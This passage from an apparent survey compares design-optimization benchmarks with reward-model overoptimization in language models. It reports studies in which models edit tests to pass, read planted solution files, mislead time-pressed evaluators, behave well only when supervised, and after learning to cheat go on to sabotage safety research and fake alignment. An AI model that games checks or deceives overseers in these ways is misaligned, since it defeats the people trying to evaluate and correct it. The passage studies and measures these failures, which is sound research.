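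Qi, Su and colleagues (2022) report in *Data-Driven Offline Decision-Making via Invariant Representation Learning* that earlier studies used true scores to pick one setting for all tasks. They do the same in their main comparison, then measure how much worse each method performs without the true scores. Their own method trains the surrogate so that its internal representation of optimized designs resembles that of the recorded ones. The surrogate then predicts scores close to the average for designs far from the data, so searching there offers no predicted benefit.

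When Qi and colleagues chose settings using true scores, this method beat COMs on the four continuous tasks they tried. When they chose settings from the dataset alone, all the methods got worse, but COMs and plain ascent declined considerably more than this method did. The size of a method's advantage therefore depends on the tuning procedure, and the second comparison is more relevant to a developer who has no true scores.

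Language-model experiments have the same weakness. In their main reinforcement-learning comparison, Coste and colleagues chose each method's KL weight by its final gold score. However, the minimum and the variance penalty matched or beat a single reward model at every weight they report, so tuning can't account for the whole advantage. Yu and colleagues show that weights from 0.6 to 0.8 all work well on GSM8K. Uehara and colleagues used a limited number of queries to the true reward to choose penalty strength and training length, following common practice in offline reinforcement learning.

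Because Ehrlich functions are formulas, researchers can directly measure how much a method depends on tuning. They can tune every method on one group of functions, freeze the settings, and test them on functions from new seeds. Rerunning each method with the best settings for each new function would then show how much perfect tuning could improve it. The plain search has to be tuned and tested the same way, including the choice of when to stop.

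## What design testbeds leave out about learned reward models

Enough of the right data would remove the surrogate's errors in most design benchmarks, but more data would not remove a reward model's errors, because the people who label the data make systematic mistakes. The optimizer also differs, since a language model starts with knowledge and behaviors from earlier training, answers many different prompts, and is used for other work afterwards. It can sometimes interfere with the program that scores it.

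### Labels that miss what people want

A reward model's error has two parts:

reward − intent = (reward − labels) + (labels − intent)

Gao and colleagues measure only the first part in their experiments, and they call this the main limitation of their work. The second part includes ordinary cases where a rater picks an answer that only appears to be what they wanted. Their example is a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. The second part also includes philosophical problems about what a person's real preferences are.

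Collecting more comparisons reduces a reward model's sampling error but doesn't correct raters' systematic mistakes. If raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one 60% of the time, the best-fitting reward under the Bradley–Terry model is about 0.4 points higher for the wrong answer. A million comparisons would only make the estimate of that gap more precise.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tried to measure the second part with human evaluators. They chose two tasks with known correct answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed every test in the dataset. They used reinforcement learning to train 7-billion-parameter models against a proxy. For the questions, the proxy was a reward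 model trained either on judgements of similar arguments or on general chatbot preferences. For the programs, it was whether the program passed the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on simple tests of their own.

The evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer or ten to judge each program, and earned more for correct judgements. "False approval" in the table is the percentage of wrong outputs they accepted, counting only problems the model got wrong both before and after training.

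| Task and proxy | Change in approval (points) | False approval before | False approval after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 29.6 | 47.9 |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. The trained question-answering models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators relied on a few tests, which the wrong programs often passed. When Wen and colleagues used true correctness as the reward, correctness improved and the models misled evaluators far less often. This suggests the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, was responsible.

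Chandna, Fluri and Carroll criticized the experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They found that the training code cut the stories from an average of about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500. They estimate that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models did not receive the story. Since the policy usually lacked the information to answer and the reward model could not check the answer, training could improve little except persuasiveness. The code also cut short about a third of the programming prompts.

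Chandna and colleagues then repeated one of the three settings with the full stories, a newer model and written reasoning before each answer. Accuracy rose with the proxy reward, from 49% to 72%. When they removed the missing text again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance and did not fall. The missing text explains why the model learned so little, but it does not fully explain why accuracy fell in the original setup. They did not repeat the human study, and they accept that optimizing for approval gives a model an incentive to mislead.

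The critique doesn't undermine the finding that evaluators accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained, even though they could consult the story. But it casts doubt on whether a well-run training process would produce such persuasive wrong answers. The experiment is good evidence that a model can exploit the gap between labels and intent when judges are short of time, but poor evidence of how large the effect usually is.

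A design problem can include this gap if the researcher trains the surrogate on biased labels and keeps the formula as the truth. The bias has to be systematic, since random errors average out. In the earlier six-letter Ehrlich experiment, a simulated judge could add b points to the score for every B, as a rater might for every confident phrase. If b is below 0.375, the highest label goes to sequences such as ABBBBC, which have a perfect true score of 1, so the bias does no harm. If b is above 0.375, the highest label goes to BBBBBB, which has a true score of 0.25. A surrogate that fits the labels perfectly gives the same sequences the highest scores, as does an ensemble of such surrogates.

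The harm therefore depends on the strength of the bias, which the researcher has to guess. Measuring human errors before optimization would not be enough to set it. In the first setting of Wen and colleagues, evaluators accepted 41% of wrong answers from the original model, but 65% after training. A researcher who set the bias from the 41% figure would make it too weak in the region where the search ends.

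### Shortcuts that come with language

Many different reward functions can explain the same set of preferences. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that a feature that merely accompanies quality can therefore be indistinguishable from one that matters. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes biases towards long answers, structured formats such as lists, and answers that agree with the user. It suggests that the bias towards structure may arise because structured answers are overrepresented among those that annotators preferred.

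These biases are weaker in newer reward models but have not disappeared. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested flattery by adding a suggested answer to the user's message and checking how often the reward model still gave the correct answer the higher score. All five reward models showed a significant bias towards agreement, although the four newer ones did much better than the oldest.

Removing one shortcut can make another worse. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model against an 8-billion-parameter reward model, with a penalty for each token in the answer. The penalty shortened the answers, but the model expressed more confidence and became less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Its multiple-choice accuracy did not change. The penalty caused these changes, since confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels without it.

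A simplified model shows how this can happen. Suppose length and confidence are jointly normal in the starting policy, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and have a correlation of −0.5 because longer answers contain more hedging. The reward model gives 1 point per unit of length and 0.5 points per unit of confidence, and the KL penalty has a weight of 1. The best policy shifts each feature's average by that feature's points plus the correlation times the other feature's points.

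| Reward | Average length | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Length and confidence | 0.75 | 0 |
| Confidence only | −0.25 | 0.5 |

When length and confidence are both rewarded, the pressure towards longer answers cancels the pressure towards confident ones, so removing the reward for length leaves nothing to offset the reward for confidence.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere or makes the answers worse. This holds even if the evaluator knows the true reward of every answer in the set, because training moves the policy to different answers. Testing the trained policy's own answers, while tracking several biases at once, does distinguish the three outcomes. They surveyed 30 published corrections and found none reported with enough evidence to tell these outcomes apart.

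Design benchmarks already meet half of this requirement because they score the designs that the search produces. A researcher could meet the other half by adding two visible features to an Ehrlich function, such as the counts of two letters in positions that the motifs do not need. Both features would raise the surrogate's training labels without changing the true score. The researcher would then remove the reward for one feature and measure how the other changed. This would work best with a generator as the optimizer, because the effect depends on how the features correlate in the starting policy.

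Pretraining is harder to imitate in a design testbed. The pretrained part of a reward model turns each answer into a list of numbers and passes it to the final layer. Liu and colleagues list one 7-billion-parameter model that uses 4,096 numbers per answer. These numbers already encode much about style and content before anyone collects a preference. A policy with similar pretraining may also be able to produce the features that the reward model misjudges. In the length-penalty experiment, the policy and the reward model both came from the Llama 3 family, but Lamparth and colleagues did not test whether this mattered.

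A researcher could build both the generator and the surrogate from a pretrained protein or DNA model. Pretraining would supply useful features only if the sequences resembled natural ones, which rules out Ehrlich functions because their letters are arbitrary. The ground truth would therefore have to come from measurements, and complete tables of measurements exist only for short sequences.

### One policy, many prompts

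Reinforcement learning trains one set of weights for all prompts, so a reward model's errors on a few prompts can change the answers to all of them. Suppose an overconfident tone lowers the true quality of every answer by 0.2. The reward model correctly subtracts 0.2 for the tone on 90% of prompts, but adds 3 points for it on the other 10%. A separate search for each prompt would use the tone only on that 10%, lowering average true quality by 0.02. A policy that has to use the same tone everywhere gains 0.12 in average reward by adopting it, but average true quality falls by 0.2, ten times as much as with separate searches.

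Sharing a policy's weights across prompts can also limit the harm from reward model errors. If the reward model makes a different, unrelated error on every prompt, best-of-n can find each one, but a policy trained with reinforcement learning may have no single behavior that exploits them all. Design testbeds could therefore exaggerate the harm from isolated errors in reinforcement learning and understate the harm from systematic ones. They match best-of-n more closely because it searches each prompt separately.

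The policy's earlier training also affects which errors it finds. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studies this with an arithmetic puzzle in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model writes its answer in one file and can also edit a second file, which contains the test. The proxy reward is whether the test passes, and the true reward is whether the answer solves the original puzzle. A program can compute both exactly.

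Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models directly on the proxy, and only two learned to cheat. The researchers then gave the other models preliminary training on about 15,600 worked examples from a stronger model, 1.2% of which happened to contain cheating. After further training on the proxy, two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters cheated more than 96% of the time, while a Llama model of similar size still almost never did.

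In Countdown-Code, the cheating rate ranged from almost zero to almost 100% depending on the model and its earlier training, even though the proxy stayed the same. This complicates Gao and colleagues' finding that policy size has little effect on overoptimization, which seemed to suggest that the proxy matters most. Their two policies had similar training and differed mainly in size. A benchmark that always starts gradient ascent from the same recorded designs would miss differences like those in Countdown-Code.

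Khalifa and colleagues also found that cheating carried over from the puzzles to ordinary programming tasks. This evidence is less exact because a language model judged which programs cheated.

Design researchers could reproduce the many-prompt setting with a family of Ehrlich functions. Each prompt would describe one function's motifs, a single generator would propose sequences for every prompt, and a single surrogate would score all the sequences. After training on some functions, the researcher could check whether the generator exploited the surrogate in the same way on new functions. The true score would still be a formula, though training would take much more compute than a search over a single sequence.

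### Optimizers that can recognize or alter a test

A language model with access to files and programs may be able to change the surrogate and tell whether anyone is measuring the result, neither of which gradient ascent can do. Adversarial Goodhart then becomes a practical concern, and the model's true score during a test may not be its score in use. A protein has the same brightness whether or not it is part of an evaluation, but a language model that recognizes an evaluation could behave differently in it.

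Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, showed that small models can learn to alter their own scoring. They trained 3- and 4-billion-parameter models on programming problems and allowed them to change the test code, without suggesting that they do so. Both models eventually relied on changing the tests. With easier problems, the 4-billion-parameter model earned enough reward from correct solutions and did not return to cheating, but the smaller model went back to it.

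Wu and Tang also looked for signs of evaluation awareness in the models' internal activity. Their measure was the average difference in activity between paired sentences that differed in whether someone would check the output. This measure tracked cheating only weakly and inconsistently. A similar measure for taking shortcuts tracked cheating much better, scoring a cheating attempt above an honest one about 97% of the time. These small models could apparently exploit an evaluator without much awareness of it. The result is weak evidence about larger models, which may represent the evaluator in more detail.

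Simple environments can include some of these problems. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) uses four small grid worlds and three robot simulations with known true performance. In one grid world, a shortcut carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present, while the true score penalizes it every time. The supervisor appears in half of the episodes, so an agent can learn to behave well only when the supervisor is there. In another, a switch makes the scoring system count worthless rocks as valuable.

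One of the robot simulations is a version of Ant, the four-legged robot whose body is a design task in Design-Bench. Opryshko and colleagues imitated a faulty sensor by adding a false bonus for both moving fast and hitting the ground hard at the same time. Ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the faults across the seven tasks. Their remedy predicts how learning from each new experience would change the agent's behaviour, and rejects the experience if the change would be harmful according to its current estimates. It performed about as well as training on the true reward, but it needed initial data without any exploits.

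The same kind of fault would be easy to add to the Ant design task, since the simulator could leave the bonus out of the true score. The search would still find the fault by trial and error, without any representation of a sensor or an evaluator. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that language models also fail in the grid worlds and that reinforcement learning does not correct the failures.

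### What cheating does to the model afterwards

A failed design doesn't change the optimizer, and a researcher can discard it. But training a language model to exploit a reward can change how it behaves elsewhere. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) trained models on programming environments with exploitable scoring. According to the summary in Jose and Stastny's *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), the models that learned to cheat also sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to be aligned with their developers' aims.

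Jose and Stastny reproduced the general effect with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They trained it on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests and gave it hints about how to pass them. They then measured misbehaviour in unrelated situations, such as one where a trading assistant could gain influence by framing a colleague. Misbehaviour rose as the model learned to cheat, but did not rise in runs where it never learned to.

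Changing the training instructions prevented most of this. When the instructions described cheating as acceptable in this case, the model still learned to cheat, but elsewhere it misbehaved about as much as models that had never learned to cheat. MacDiarmid and colleagues had found the same, but a replication by Golechha and colleagues (2026) found no measurable benefit on the models they tested.

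This remedy would appear useless on a design benchmark, because it does not reduce exploitation of the proxy or improve the true score. It only improves what the model does on other tasks. A design benchmark could also lead researchers to overrate a remedy that raises the true score during training but leaves the remaining cheating just as harmful to later behaviour.

Jose and Stastny also tested a remedy that seemed to change the model's beliefs about cheating but did not reduce its later misbehaviour. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that described cheating as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model then spoke more favourably of cheating, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, its misbehaviour scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had not seen the documents.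 These scores are less exact than those of a design formula because they depend partly on another language model's judgements.

To reproduce this effect, a design testbed would have to use a language model as the optimizer and then test it on unrelated tasks. Even then, the effect might not appear with a surrogate that scores strings of arbitrary letters. Jose and Stastny attribute the spread to an existing association between cheating and other bad behaviour, and a model might not associate writing too many Bs with bad behaviour.

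### Planted flaws that a program can detect

Some recent testbeds give language models a chance to cheat and use a program to detect whether they take it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) adds a wrapper to existing text games. The model can play normally or use a simulated file system that contains planted shortcuts. The wrapper records 1 for each action that uses a shortcut and 0 for every other action, so no human or language model has to judge the behaviour.

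The benchmark covers 21 games and four kinds of shortcut. In single-player games, the model may find a file with the solution or exploit a bug in the game's code. In two-player games, it may read the opponent's instructions or insert text into what the opponent sees. Roth and colleagues tested 12 models in sequences of three games with a shared memory, and counted a sequence as cheating if the model used a shortcut in any of its games.

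Average cheating rates ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast, with a mean of 17.2%. Models exploited planted bugs most often, in 34.8% of sequences, and altered the opponent's view least often, in 3.8%. In separate experiments with fewer models, cheating generally rose with the difficulty of the game. Explicitly forbidding cheating reduced it but did not eliminate it. A model that had cheated once in a sequence almost always cheated again.

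Detection is exact, but the rates come from few observations. With five bug games and five sequences per game, GPT-5.4's 28% rate on bugs is 7 of 25 sequences, and Grok's 32% is 8. The program also cannot determine intent. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that a model may open a file out of curiosity or trigger a bug by accident.

Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, applied the method to 89 practical programming and computer tasks. They added a folder containing each task's reference solution and tests, and monitored whether an agent opened the files. They ran five agents under five sets of instructions. For four of those sets, the table gives the percentage of completed runs with at least one detected access.

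| Model | No warning | General warning against cheating | Told to avoid solution and test files | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7 | 11.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7 | 17.4 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5 | 15.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9 | 25.0 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7 | 59.8 | 7.0 | 16.3 |

A general warning roughly halved the rate for four models but did not help with Gemini. The general warning is the most realistic one, because developers cannot warn a model about a specific flaw they have not discovered. Specific instructions worked much better, although some agents still opened the files.

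The figures without a warning are hard to interpret as cheating. Roth and colleagues write that a note in the folder indicated agents should not explore it, but the text they reproduce only describes the contents. In one case Claude Opus 5 read the tests, told the user and offered to redo the task without them. A user might reasonably accept that. The count also includes agents that opened a file but might have solved the task anyway.

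Roth and colleagues describe their method as "sound but not complete", meaning that every recorded access happened but agents may have cheated in ways the monitor did not cover. They therefore treat the rates as lower bounds on cheating. Given the doubtful cases, it is safer to treat the rates as exact only for access to the planted files. Countdown-Code measures the true objective more directly because it checks every answer against the original puzzle. It catches any exploit that earns a reward for a wrong answer, including ones nobody planned, but not a model that tampers with the test and also solves the puzzle.

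These testbeds also cost far more to run than a formula. The 2,225 runs on the terminal tasks cost about $2,500, or $1.12 each. At that price, 3.2 million runs, matching the number of true scores in the full-scale Ehrlich experiment, would cost about $3.6 million. Samples are small here too, and the gap between Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 5 without a warning is only about 1.2 standard errors. Neither hack-verifiable benchmark varies optimization pressure. Both measure what finished models do, so they cannot show when a true score peaks during training. A researcher could train models in these environments to find out, at additional cost.

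Rankings do not reliably carry over even from one language-model testbed to another. Roth and colleagues ran four of their models on two other cheating benchmarks. The models cheated on 78% to 100% of the tasks in one, which rewards programs for passing impossible tests, and on at most 2% in the other. Of the four, GLM-5.2 cheated most often on the terminal tasks but least often on the impossible tests. Rankings of remedies might be more stable than these rankings of models, but it isn't safe to assume so.

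Planted flaws may also differ from the ones that ordinary training produces. A model that recognizes a planted folder as a trap could leave it alone and still exploit a real flaw, so a low exploitation rate might reflect evaluation awareness. Wen and colleagues found a related problem when they tested a method for detecting deception from a model's internal activity. The method worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but it did little better than chance on Wen and colleagues' own programming model, which had learned to mislead evaluators without anyone training it to.
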